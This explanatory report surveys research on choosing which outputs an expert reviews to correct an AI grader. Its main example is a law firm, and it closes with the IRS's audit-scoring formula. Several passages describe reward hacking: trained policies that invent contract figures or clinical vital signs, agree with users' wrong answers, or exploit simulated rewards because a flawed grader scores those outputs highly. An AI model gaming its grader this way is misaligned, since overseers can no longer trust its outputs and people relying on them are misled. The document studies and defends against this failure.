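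They graded pairs because comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Two graders could agree on every comparison but score the same response 3 and 103, which would make an ensemble appear to disagree strongly. The difference between two responses' scores doesn't have this ambiguity.

Instead of an ensemble, Xu and colleagues measured how far a pair lies from the training data. The grader turns each pair into a list of numbers, φ. After training, one more pass through the data produces a matrix, Σ, which records how well the training pairs cover each direction in the space of such lists. The uncertainty of a new pair is

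u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

where λ is a scaling constant. The product φᵀΣφ is small when the training data covers similar pairs well, so u is close to 1 for familiar pairs and rises for unfamiliar ones. The grader also divides its estimate by u, which makes its predictions on unfamiliar pairs less extreme. All this takes a single model, whereas an ensemble has to run several.

During training, the policy writes four responses to each prompt, which makes six pairs. For each pair, training uses the grader's estimate if u is below a threshold. If u is above it, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses and either picks one or declares a tie. A pick counts as a near-certain preference, and a tie counts as an even chance. Each response's advantage is its average estimated lead over the other three.

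For comparison, Xu and colleagues sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. They first tested both methods on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two sets of comparisons with known answers. The responses in RM-Bench are designed to mislead graders that respond to style. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Test | Share of pairs sent | None sent | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | All sent |
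|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.3 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 92.3 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 68.0 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

Uncertain pairs also took DeepSeek-R1 longer to judge, and difficult contracts would probably take the lawyer more than 20 minutes each. But the method was still more accurate than random selection at equal running time. In about 540 seconds, it sent 24% of the RewardBench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 and reached 90.6% accuracy, while random selection sent 42.5% and reached 89.1%.

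Selecting pairs by uncertainty had a smaller effect on the trained policy. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs, 28.5% when it judged a similar number of randomly chosen pairs, and 28.1% with no outside judge. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, selection by uncertainty scored 7.71 and random selection 7.45 when about 18% of pairs went to the judge, but random selection led 7.71 to 7.65 when only about 6.5% did.

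Some of these differences may be noise. When a random 6.5% or so of pairs went to the outside judge, the policy won only 26.5% on Arena-Hard, worse than with no outside judge. It is hard to see why replacing a few of the weaker grader's verdicts with better ones would do harm.

Xu and colleagues also didn't retrain their grader. Each verdict from DeepSeek-R1 affected only the pair it was about, and they describe feeding the verdicts back into the grader as a natural extension. The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty can locate a grader's errors, but it didn't test whether reviewing some pairs improves the scores of the others. The law firm needs that improvement too, because the lawyer won't read every draft.

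### Choosing labels to train a grader

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, did train graders on the selected labels. For each prompt, they had responses from a pool of 30 open models. An ensemble estimated the quality of every response and its own uncertainty about that estimate. One of nine rules then chose the responses to compare, and in most cases a large language model, standing in for human reviewers, decided which was better. Melikidze and colleagues used the comparisons to train a new grader and, separately, to train a policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred responses more likely without a separate grader.

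Three of the rules show what is at stake:

- InfoMax chooses the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities, so it goes by uncertainty alone.
- DeltaUCB chooses the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other.
- DRTS draws a plausible score for each response at random, then pairs a response that scored highest with one that scored lowest.

DeltaUCB and DRTS both favour pairs that may differ greatly in quality. The table shows how many points each rule added to the starting model's score.

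| Rule | Gain for the grader (RewardBench 2) | Gain for the policy (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| DRTS | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues found that choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than choosing at random for training a grader, and worse for training a policy. They treat differences below 2 points for graders and 0.8 points for policies as insignificant. They suggest that a pair of answers with a wide gap in quality gives a clearer signal than two good answers of similar quality.

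The paper's main claim is that its method can match or beat existing ones with one-sixth of the data. That holds for the policies, which needed only 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons to outperform those trained on 60,000 with other methods. The graders needed about 40,000 to match training on the complete dataset without active selection, so active selection saved closer to a third of the data. Random selection also worked well for graders, perhaps because they benefit more from variety than from wide gaps.

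The pool probably helped as well, because thirty models of very different ability produce many pairs in which one response is much better than the other, while 16 drafts of one contract by the same policy may all be about equally good. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in that harder setting, where all the responses came from the policy being trained. The selection rule picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest estimated gap in quality. Reward models and language models provided the labels. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

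The one exception was a small model, Gemma-2B, which Oh and colleagues trained to be harmless. Random selection sometimes ruined its general abilities. With one of the judges, random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of about 10 points, while active selection kept it steady. Stronger models, including one smaller than Gemma-2B, benefited much less from active selection. No model in the study had more than 7 billion parameters. The extra computing time would also matter less to the law firm, because the lawyer's time costs so much more. Still, these experiments give the firm little reason to expect large savings from selecting episodes by uncertainty alone.

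### Reviews that could change the policy

The purpose of an accurate grader is to train a better policy, and some of the grader's errors don't affect the policy. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that gathers food for a person whose tastes it doesn't yet know. The robot can take only four steps, which leaves two routes worth considering. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the person's opinion of those two foods can't affect the choice. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, whereas if it tried to learn every reward equally well, it would ask about all four foods.

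Their method, IDRL, finds the two promising policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then selects the question whose answer would reduce that uncertainty most. For contracts, if every promising policy includes the same confidentiality clause, the lawyer need not spend time judging that clause.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, apply a similar idea to a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a policy trained with a learned grader falls short of the best possible policy by at most

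data term + [2α / (1 − γ)] × √(average σ²)

σ is the grader's uncertainty about the reward in a state, and the average covers the states the best policy would visit. The factor α sets the width of the grader's confidence interval, and γ determines how much future rewards count. Labels cannot change the data term, which depends only on the recordings. They can reduce σ, but the limit falls only if they reduce it in states the best policy would visit.

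Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the method, called SURE, works with an estimate:

1. Fit a grader to the labels collected so far, and train a policy on its rewards.
2. Take the recorded states that this policy values most as targets.
3. For each unlabelled state, estimate how much the policy would go on to visit states like the targets. Mix the result with how often the state occurs in the recordings, in case the targets are wrong. Call this reachability ρ.
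4. Label the state with the highest score, and repeat.

The score is

score = ρ × σ² / (1 + σ²)

A state with σ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.01 scores 0.0045. One with σ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1 scores 0.0083, so it ranks higher even though the grader's uncertainty about it is much lower.

Zhang and colleagues tested SURE on simulated control tasks, using recorded simulator rewards as labels instead of human ones. The table shows the percentage of recorded states that needed labels for the policy to reach 95% of the performance achieved with every state labelled.

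| Task | SURE | IDRL, adapted | Reachability only | Uncertainty only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.46 | 1.96 | 2.25 |
| Large maze | 0.15 | 0.64 | 2.51 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Running robot | 0.71 | 6.18 | 4.10 | 2.49 | 7.06 |

In the mazes, selecting by uncertainty alone was only slightly better than random selection, because it wasted labels on places that no good route passes through. Selecting by reachability alone can also fail, since it relies on the current grader's estimate of value. SURE's advantage over random selection also depends on the goal. To reach 80% of the full result with the running robot, SURE needed 0.30% of the labels, compared with 0.36% for random selection.

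These results may not carry over to contracts, because the lawyer has to judge a whole draft, while a simulator can label a single moment. The recordings were also fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of drafts, so the firm would have to choose reviews that also cover drafts the policy might write later.

### Reading the highest scores first

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used a much simpler rule. At regular intervals, their system showed a person the image that a classifier had rated most likely to show success since the last query. The person said whether the task was complete, and the system added the answer to the classifier's training data. The robot's reward was the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability of success. They used this method to train a real robot arm, working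 from camera images, to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf.

Reviewing high-scoring episodes helps find the errors that a policy can exploit. Training moves the policy towards high scores, so these errors are false acceptances, meaning failures that the grader scores highly. Singh and colleagues say that choosing the most uncertain images did not work very well, because removing these errors mattered more than being accurate everywhere. Successes are also rarer than failures in most tasks, so a high-scoring episode is a useful example even when the grader was right.

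The person supplied 80 example images of success for each task and answered 25 to 75 queries, which covered less than half a percent of the robot's time steps. Singh and colleagues compared this method with a fixed classifier and with VICE, which treats everything the robot does as a failure and trains the classifier to distinguish it from the examples. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

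| Task | Fixed classifier | Queries | VICE | VICE with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The queries clearly helped with the mug, and with the book when combined with VICE. But the robot trials included no randomly chosen queries, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from picking the highest scores. A person can also check an image of a mug at a glance, so a wasted query takes much less time than a wasted contract review.

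### When the grader is confidently wrong

A rule based on uncertainty will not send draft 1 to the lawyer, because both graders give it a 98% chance of passing. Adding more graders may not help, because they would all learn from the same reviews. If those reviews include hardly any invented figures in annexes, all the graders are likely to miss them. Choosing the drafts that differ most from the training data can fail too. An invented liability cap looks much like a real one, so the draft resembles hundreds the lawyer has passed.

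Some of the grader's errors in Xu and colleagues' experiment were of this kind. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the grader was right only 44.9% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Sending the most uncertain 44% of all RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised its accuracy on that part to 65.3%, but sending every pair raised it to 78.9%. Much of the gap between those two results came from pairs that the uncertainty measure had marked as familiar.

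Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that disagreement within an ensemble can shrink to nothing while the true uncertainty stays the same. This happens when the available data contains no information about the question and all the models converge on the same prediction. In one experiment, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate fell about a thousandfold while the true value did not change. Young also shows that networks fitted closely to a single dataset can disagree only because their random starting values differ.

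The same paper complicates the idea of reducible uncertainty, because whether a review can reduce uncertainty depends on where the draft comes from. Suppose the lawyer either always accepts estimated figures in annexes or always rejects them, but none of the reviewed drafts has such a figure. The firm could learn which is true from a single review of a draft that has one, but not from a million more reviews of drafts that don't. If one draft in a thousand has such a figure, the lawyer would need to review roughly a thousand random drafts to find one.

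The highest-score rule can find confident errors, but it may take many reviews because most drafts that score 0.98 deserve that score. If 2% of the top-scoring drafts have an invented figure in an annex, the lawyer must read about 50 to find one. Choosing drafts at random would work as well if the fault were equally common among all drafts. The rule becomes more useful once training has pushed the policy towards the grader's mistake. If 30% of the top-scoring drafts contained an invented figure, she would find one after three or four reviews, but the policy would already have learned to invent them.

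## Which reviews make a grader safe to train against?

The firm can train a copy of the policy against the current grader, so that the copy learns to exploit the grader's confident errors before the real policy does. The lawyer reviews some of the copy's drafts to find these errors, and the firm corrects the grader. It then throws the copy away and trains the real policy from the original starting point.

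The trial run helps because a grader can be accurate on the drafts the policy writes today and badly wrong on those it will write after training. The 200 drafts the firm held back for testing came from the untrained policy, so testing on them can't detect this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and policies as the central obstacle in reward modelling. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the trained policy's performance depends on how accurately the grader scores high-value responses, whereas most earlier analyses looked at the grader's overall error.

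Dandapanthula and colleagues worked out which episodes an expert should review to prepare a grader for training. Their grader is a prompted judge.

### How training enlarges a rare error

Write π(x) for the probability that the current policy produces draft x, h(x) for the expert's score and j(x) for the judge's. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training against any reward f turns π into

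π_f(x) = π(x) e^(βf(x)) / Σ π(y) e^(βf(y))

where the sum runs over all possible drafts y. This is called an exponential tilt. It multiplies each draft's probability by e^(βf(x)), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β is the optimisation pressure. If one draft scores a point higher than another, training makes it e^β times as common relative to the other. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula is the exact solution to a widely used objective, which rewards high scores and penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. A higher β means a weaker penalty.

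Suppose 1% of the current drafts have an invented figure in an annex and the rest are sound. The lawyer would score the sound drafts 0 and the bad ones −1. The judge also gives the sound drafts 0, but it gives the bad ones 2. With β = 4, the pressure times the overrating is 8, and e⁸ is about 2,981. After training, the share of bad drafts is

0.01 × 2,981 / (0.01 × 2,981 + 0.99) = 0.97

The share rises steeply with the pressure:

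| Pressure × overrating | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts after training | 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |

If the lawyer first reviews 100 random drafts, the chance that none of them is bad is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. So more than a third of the time, the judge's grades would match hers on all 100 drafts, and the firm would then train a policy that invents figures in nearly every contract.

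A thousand random reviews would include about ten bad drafts. Whether that is enough depends on how far each correction carries over to other drafts. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse an unfavourable case, in which a review corrects the judge only on the kind of output reviewed. Suppose there are 50 equally common kinds of invented figure, such as liability caps, delivery dates and interest rates. Each kind appears in 0.02% of drafts, so it has an 82% chance of not appearing in a thousand random reviews. About 41 of the 50 kinds would go uncorrected, and the trained policy would still write bad drafts 96% of the time.

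In this model, K kinds of bad output together make up a share ε of all outputs. Random reviewing needs on the order of (K/ε) log K reviews, and any method of choosing reviews needs at least about K log K. At ε = 0.01, the best possible method needs about a hundredth as many reviews as random selection.

### Coverage

The main theorem limits the damage that an imperfect correction can do. Let r be the judge's score after correction and ρ the distribution from which the firm draws drafts for review. The regret is the gap between the policy trained on r and the one the firm would get if the lawyer scored every episode. Dandapanthula and colleagues measure it by the expert's score, minus the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They prove that

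regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × recalibration error

The recalibration error is the variance of h − r among drafts drawn from ρ. It is a variance because adding the same amount to every score has no effect on training. The coverage factor is the highest ratio, over all drafts, of how often a trained policy would write a draft to how often the firm would pick that draft for review. The policies included are those trained on r, on h and on every blend of the two.

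In the example where 1% of drafts are bad, the judge's error has a variance of only 0.09 under random review, because the other 99% contribute nothing to it. But bad drafts make up 97% of what the trained policy writes and only 1% of what the lawyer reads, so the coverage factor is about 97. If half of the reviewed drafts were bad, the coverage factor would be about 2, and the same error would have a variance of 2.25. The firm would then notice the error and could correct it.

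More reviews can reduce the recalibration error, but only on the kinds of draft that the firm samples. The coverage factor depends on where the reviews come from, so Dandapanthula and colleagues focus on making that factor small.

### The envelope

Nobody can calculate the coverage factor in advance, because it depends on how the expert would score every draft. Dandapanthula and colleagues get round this by considering a whole set of plausible rewards. For each draft, they find the highest probability that any policy trained on one of those rewards would give it. They then divide these maximums by their total so that they add up to 1:

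ρ*(x) = max π_f(x) / Σ max π_f(y)

where each maximum is over all plausible rewards f. The result is the envelope distribution. A small example with three possible drafts and two plausible rewards shows how it works:

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on reward 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Policy trained on reward 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Higher of the two | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
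| Envelope (divided by 1.80) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

If the firm reviewed only drafts from the first policy, it would rarely see draft C, which the second policy writes 40 times as often as the first. If it samples drafts from the envelope instead, neither policy writes any draft more than 1.8 times as often as that draft appears among the reviews. A theorem Yuri Shtarkov published in 1987, in work on data compression, implies that no other distribution has a lower worst-case ratio.

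The plausible rewards in the paper are those close to the judge's current scores. Two numbers define "close". M limits how much the corrections vary over the drafts of a policy already trained against the judge, and S limits how much the corrections to any two drafts can differ. Under these limits, the envelope depends only on s, the probability that the judge-trained policy gives to a draft. Before the final division, its value is

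s / [s + (1 − s) e^(−βσ)], where σ = min(M / √(s(1 − s)), S)

The reward that most favours a draft adds σ to that draft's score and leaves every other score unchanged. The formula gives the draft's probability after training on that reward.

If the pressure is high enough for the chosen limits, the envelope gives each of the 50 kinds of invented figure at least 1 review in 102. The chance that a thousand reviews would miss one or more kinds is then under 0.3%.

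The corrected judge's scores must be within these limits, and the theorem's guarantee holds only if the expert's true scores are too. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this typically can't be verified for the expert's scores. In practice, they set M close to the typical difference between judge and expert on the judge-trained policy's outputs. The firm would need some of the lawyer's reviews to estimate that difference.

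### Drawing the drafts from a trial run

To use the envelope, the firm needs the throwaway copy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the policy against the uncorrected judge.
2. Let the copy write a draft, and calculate s by multiplying together the probabilities it gave to each successive fragment of text.
3. Keep the draft with probability 1 / (1 + s e^(βS)), and otherwise discard it.
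4. Repeat until there are enough drafts for the expert.

The formula in step 3 is a close approximation for long documents, where any exact text has a tiny probability. The firm would keep a draft with s = e^(−βS) half the time. It would keep a draft ten times as probable 9% of the time, and one a tenth as probable 91% of the time. The lawyer therefore sees fewer of the copy's most typical drafts and more of its unusual ones.

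This filtering, known as rejection sampling, can be wasteful. In one of the paper's simulations, the copy would have had to produce about 240,000 outputs for each one kept. The alternative is to train the copy with an extra reward for outputs it would otherwise rarely produce. That worked in problems small enough to list every possible output, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have not yet shown that it works for language models. For their clinical experiment, they chose S so that the filter would keep about 80% of the notes.

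### Invented vital signs

In that experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The judge was a slightly larger model that awarded up to two points for each of nine elements, including vital signs and the treatment plan. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for the expert, and no physicians took part.

The judge rewarded notes for including vital signs, even when the transcript contained none. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal. The note gave a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other readings, all invented. The judge scored it 18 out of 18, while the reference model gave it 0.5 out of 1.

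Dandapanthula and colleagues compared two ways of choosing eight notes for labelling. One took them from the untrained policy, and the other used the envelope. GPT-5.6 Sol, another language model, then rewrote the judge's rubric using the eight notes and their scores. The researchers trained the policy against each revised judge by DPO and tested it on 16 other conversations. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The table shows the averages after 128 training updates.

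| | Untrained policy | Reviews from untrained policy | Reviews from envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, according to the reference model | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness, according to the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The original judge rated both trained policies' notes as more complete than the untrained policy's. After 32 updates, only 0.5% of each trained policy's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a short training run would not have revealed the problem.

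The rubrics from one of the seeds suggest why the results diverged. Even the rubric based on the untrained policy's notes included a warning against inventing vital signs, but it usually only capped the score for that element at one point out of two. Since a note that left out vital signs got no points, a policy could still gain one by inventing them. The rubric based on envelope notes gave no points for any invented set of readings. Seeing a blatant case seems to have led the editor to choose a penalty large enough to remove the incentive.

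Revising the rubric using eight reviews of the untrained policy's notes was hardly better than leaving it unchanged. After 64 updates with one seed, 13 of 64 notes had at least three invented vital signs, compared with 15 under the unchanged rubric. When the rubric was revised using envelope notes, none did.

The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 18.8 percentage points runs from 4.7 to 40.6, and one seed alone produced 26 bad notes out of 64. When the researchers kept the labelled notes and rubrics from another seed and repeated only the training, the difference shrank to about 4 points, with 10 bad notes out of 128 with the envelope and 15 out of 128 without it.

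An earlier version of the experiment used older models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both the reference and the editor. Of 1,600 notes per policy, 0.8% had three or more invented vital signs before training. That share rose to 22.1% after training against the original judge and 17.4% with reviews from the untrained policy, but fell to 0.2% with envelope reviews. This version used only one seed, but its results make it less likely that the main finding depends on particular models.

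### A judge that rewards agreement

The second experiment tested the theory more directly. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only the correct answer or the user's. The model had a factual note to help it and chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The judge had instructions to reward agreement with the user, so it overrated those rare mistakes. The researchers used the known correct answers as the expert's labels.

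The effect of training was calculated from the exponential tilt, without training the model. In this calculation, optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7% at β = 4. The rate was about 6% at β = 1 and about 90% at β = 8.

The researchers then corrected the judge on the answers they had labelled. After 256 labels, the error rate was still above 33% if the answers were drawn from the model, but 2.1% if they were drawn from the envelope, which was lower than before optimisation. The model's answers were correct 97% of the time, and the judge already scored correct answers properly, so most of those labels changed nothing. Half the answers drawn from the envelope were wrong, because a plausible correction to the judge could make either answer dominate after training. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with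 more than 14,000 from the model.

The set-up favours the envelope because each label corrected the score of only one answer to one question. A grader that learned from ten cases not to reward false agreement could apply the lesson to every question, and ordinary reviews might then match the envelope much sooner.

### Is the trial run enough on its own?

The firm could skip the filtering step and send the lawyer a random selection of the copy's drafts. Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried this on the clinical notes. After 64 updates, 29 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs when training used reviews of the untrained policy's notes, compared with four for envelope reviews and one for unfiltered reviews of the copy's notes. The unfiltered reviews also led to slightly fewer unsupported claims than the envelope reviews. The filter kept most notes, so 17 of the 24 notes each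 method chose over the three seeds were the same. The clinical result is therefore good evidence for a trial run, but not for the envelope's extra weighting.

In the trivia experiment, the weighting helped a little. After 256 labels, the error rate was 4.8% with unfiltered reviews and 2.1% with the envelope.

It made a large difference in a simulation with four kinds of bad output, which the judge scored 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The copy produced almost only the first kind, so the reviews corrected only that one, and the next policy could still exploit the other three. After 64 labels, the regret was still above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 with no correction. An equal mixture of drafts from the copy and from the untrained policy did no better. The envelope reduced the regret to below 0.2. A contract grader might have the same weakness if it greatly overrates invented liability caps and overrates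 misquoted statutes slightly less. The copy would fill its drafts with invented caps, so the lawyer might never see a misquoted statute.

Reviewing only the copy's drafts also fails when the judge underrates good work. Suppose the judge marks down contracts that correctly leave a blank where the client's file gives no figure. Training would teach the copy to avoid blanks, so the lawyer would see few of them and have few chances to correct the judge. Reviewing drafts from the untrained policy would reveal this error. In theory the envelope finds it too, because it favours drafts that the copy has become unlikely to write.

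However, the envelope doesn't distinguish rare harmful drafts from rare harmless ones. In the simulation, removing more than 90% of the regret took 16 labels when there were five possible outputs, and 64 when there were 17. Contracts can vary harmlessly in countless ways, so the firm could never review every variation. It would have to rely on the corrected grader to apply each verdict to similar drafts, as the rewritten rubrics did with invented vital signs, but the theorems don't guarantee that the grader will do so.

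If the trial run is as long as the real one, it roughly doubles the computation. That is probably worthwhile for the firm, because the lawyer's workload stays the same. Choosing drafts by the grader's uncertainty would avoid the extra run, but would miss errors the grader makes with high confidence.

### Patching a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also let a policy exploit a faulty reward and use the results to correct it. They start with a reward that a person has written by hand and assume that it is mostly right. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, learns a correction g and adds it to the original:

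repaired reward = original reward + g

They tested it on four simulated tasks in which the original reward leads to bad behaviour:

- In a traffic simulation, the reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The self-driving cars block the on-ramp, so that traffic already on the motorway can move fast.
- In a pandemic simulation, the reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the policy keeps strict rules even when few people are infected.
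- In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the reward puts saving money first, and the policy neglects the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, an agent should water tomatoes. Standing at a sprinkler makes them all look watered, so it stays there.

Each round starts by training a policy on the current reward. The method then compares episodes from that policy with episodes from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. With 19 episodes from each policy, there are 19 × 19 = 361 pairs to compare. The largest task used 79 episodes from each, or 6,241 pairs per round. At the end of the round, the method fits g to all the comparisons collected so far.

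The lawyer could read 38 drafts in about 13 hours. Comparing each draft with 19 others would take longer, and the 361 answers would overlap heavily. In the experiments, a program generated every preference from the task's true reward.

The reference policy's episodes include behavior that is missing from the trained policy's. In the grid world, a rival method compared only the trained policy's own episodes, nearly all of which headed for the sprinkler. Those that passed more tomatoes on the way were better, so the method raised the reward for that route. The agent never learned about the tomatoes in the other half of the grid. Comparisons with the reference policy showed that going to the sprinkler was itself a mistake. A reference policy with random parameters worked about as well as the usual one, which suggests that the reference policy must behave differently from the trained policy but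 need not be good at the task.

A comparison shows that the reward ranked two episodes wrongly, but not which score to change. Suppose the grader gives an invented cap 9 and an honest blank 8, and the lawyer prefers the blank. The firm could raise the honest draft to 10 or lower the invented one to 7. Raising the honest draft might also reward its clumsy wording. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore prefer to lower the score of the worse episode. They use a loss with three parts:

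loss = preference loss + λ₁ × (average squared correction where the original ranking was right) + λ₂ × (average squared correction to the better episode where it was wrong)

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second part discourages changes to scores that already gave the right ranking. The third penalizes raising the better episode's score, so the correction falls mainly on the worse one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as comparisons accumulate, so the data can override the assumptions behind these two parts if they turn out to be wrong.

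The repaired rewards produced policies that outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. After two rounds, the method clearly beat every alternative on three of the tasks. On traffic, it matched an approach that learns a reward from scratch, but that approach was unstable on other tasks. After 1,800 comparisons in the grid world, it rewarded the agent for entering any square with a tomato, so the agent stayed at one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly.

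Both the special loss and the reference policy contributed to these results. With the standard loss alone, the method gave too much credit to the reference policy's poor decisions and became less stable. Other reward-repair methods, even with the special loss added, still needed more comparisons than this one on every task except traffic.

The special loss suits rewards that are too generous to bad behaviour, but the method also repaired some that were too harsh on good behaviour. The method could not repair a reward with random parameters. It also did worse when the simulated reviewer made more mistakes, for example judging 75% of pairs correctly instead of 90%.

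The accompanying guarantee is only that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This is weak when the reference policy is random. The proof also requires error-free preferences and comparisons that cover every episode either policy could produce, which the firm could not arrange for contracts.

The repairs don't always hold up when new policies are trained on the repaired reward for longer than in the repair rounds. Longer training did no harm on the traffic task and helped on the pandemic task, but on the diabetes task performance eventually deteriorated. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training the final policy for the same number of steps as the policies used to repair the reward. By the same logic, the firm should train its throwaway copy for at least as long as the real policy, so that the lawyer sees what the grader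 encourages after that much training.

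## How do tax authorities score every return from a sample of audits?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same problem as the law firm, because it receives far more tax returns than its examiners can check. It audits a small random sample in depth, fits a scoring formula to the results and uses the formula to score every return. The scores help it decide whom to audit. The IRS has worked this way since 1971, and taxpayers know that it may check their returns.

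### A formula fitted to random audits

Before the IRS had a scoring formula, hundreds of its most experienced examiners sorted through millions of returns a year by hand. This left them less time for audits, and they didn't all choose returns by the same standard, according to *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). In 1963 the IRS tried a computer system based on examiners' experience, but it flagged more returns than they could audit. The IRS introduced its formula, the Discriminant Function (DIF), in 1971.

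*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes DIF as a modified form of linear discriminant analysis. This standard method finds the weighted sum of a return's entries that best separates two groups, such as returns that an audit would change significantly and returns that it wouldn't. An activation probe works in much the same way, but uses a language model's internal numbers instead of a return's entries. The IRS computes a DIF score for each return as it arrives. Examiners then review the highest-scoring returns and, for each one, either choose issues to audit or accept it as filed.

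The random audits first came from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program (TCMP), which covered about 50,000 individual returns roughly every three years, according to *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data* by B. Erard & Associates. The IRS then went without a detailed study from the late 1980s until its National Research Program (NRP) audited about 47,000 returns for 2001, according to *Tax Administration* (2003) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

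GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the sample has since shrunk from 12,500–14,200 returns a year between 2006 and 2015 to about 4,000 for 2017, a cut that the IRS attributes to declining resources. These audits are expensive because examiners check the return almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers only a few issues.

The IRS samples some kinds of return at higher rates than others. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) explains that the IRS sorted the 2017 returns into 88 groups by features such as income and type of business. A computer gave every return a random number between 0 and 1 and selected it if the number was no higher than the group's sampling rate. The chance of selection ranged from 1 in 58,692 to 1 in 138 and was higher for people with high incomes. The IRS drew more than 10,900 returns, then cut the sample to 4,000 because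 it lacked staff.

The IRS keeps the DIF formula secret, and according to TIGTA, only a few employees can see the details of how the agency develops it. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) confirms that the IRS still uses DIF, but most of the passage about it is redacted.

The IRS audits few tax returns. Taxpayers filed nearly 196 million returns of all kinds in 2017, and the IRS examined about 991,000 the following year, or half a percent. The number has since halved, to 497,621 audits closed in fiscal year 2025, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. The rate varies widely with income. The IRS audited 6.6% of people who reported $10 million or more for 2021, but 0.9% of those who reported between $1 million and $5 million. The tax blog Taxgirl (2026) reports that the IRS began about 307,000 audits of individuals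 in 2025, compared with 387,000 the year before, a fall of about a fifth, although the blog puts it at 30%.

DIF selects only some of the returns that are audited. It accounted for 59% of the 1.1 million audits of returns from 1992 to 1994 that GAO's *Tax Administration* (1999) analysed. From 2014 to 2018, it accounted for 45% of the field audits of individuals done by the division that covers small businesses and the self-employed. In a field audit, an examiner meets the taxpayer, but most audits are done by letter and cover only one or a few items.

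In those same years, a field audit chosen by DIF led to an average assessment of $15,185, compared with $5,952 for an NRP audit. The formula therefore does much better than chance, especially as the NRP sample already favours high incomes. But TIGTA also found that, more often than not, the returns with the highest scores didn't lead to the highest assessments. The IRS disputed that analysis.

### Audits chosen by score

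Fitting DIF only to the audits that DIF selects could preserve its errors, although it could also save the IRS money because random audits are far less productive. Suppose the formula gives online sellers low scores because few of them cheated in the original sample. Ten years later, 30% of them cheat. Examiners who follow the scores don't audit those returns, so they find nothing that contradicts the formula, and if the IRS refits it to their audits, online sellers will keep getting low scores. A random sample that includes 100 online sellers would find about 30 who cheat.

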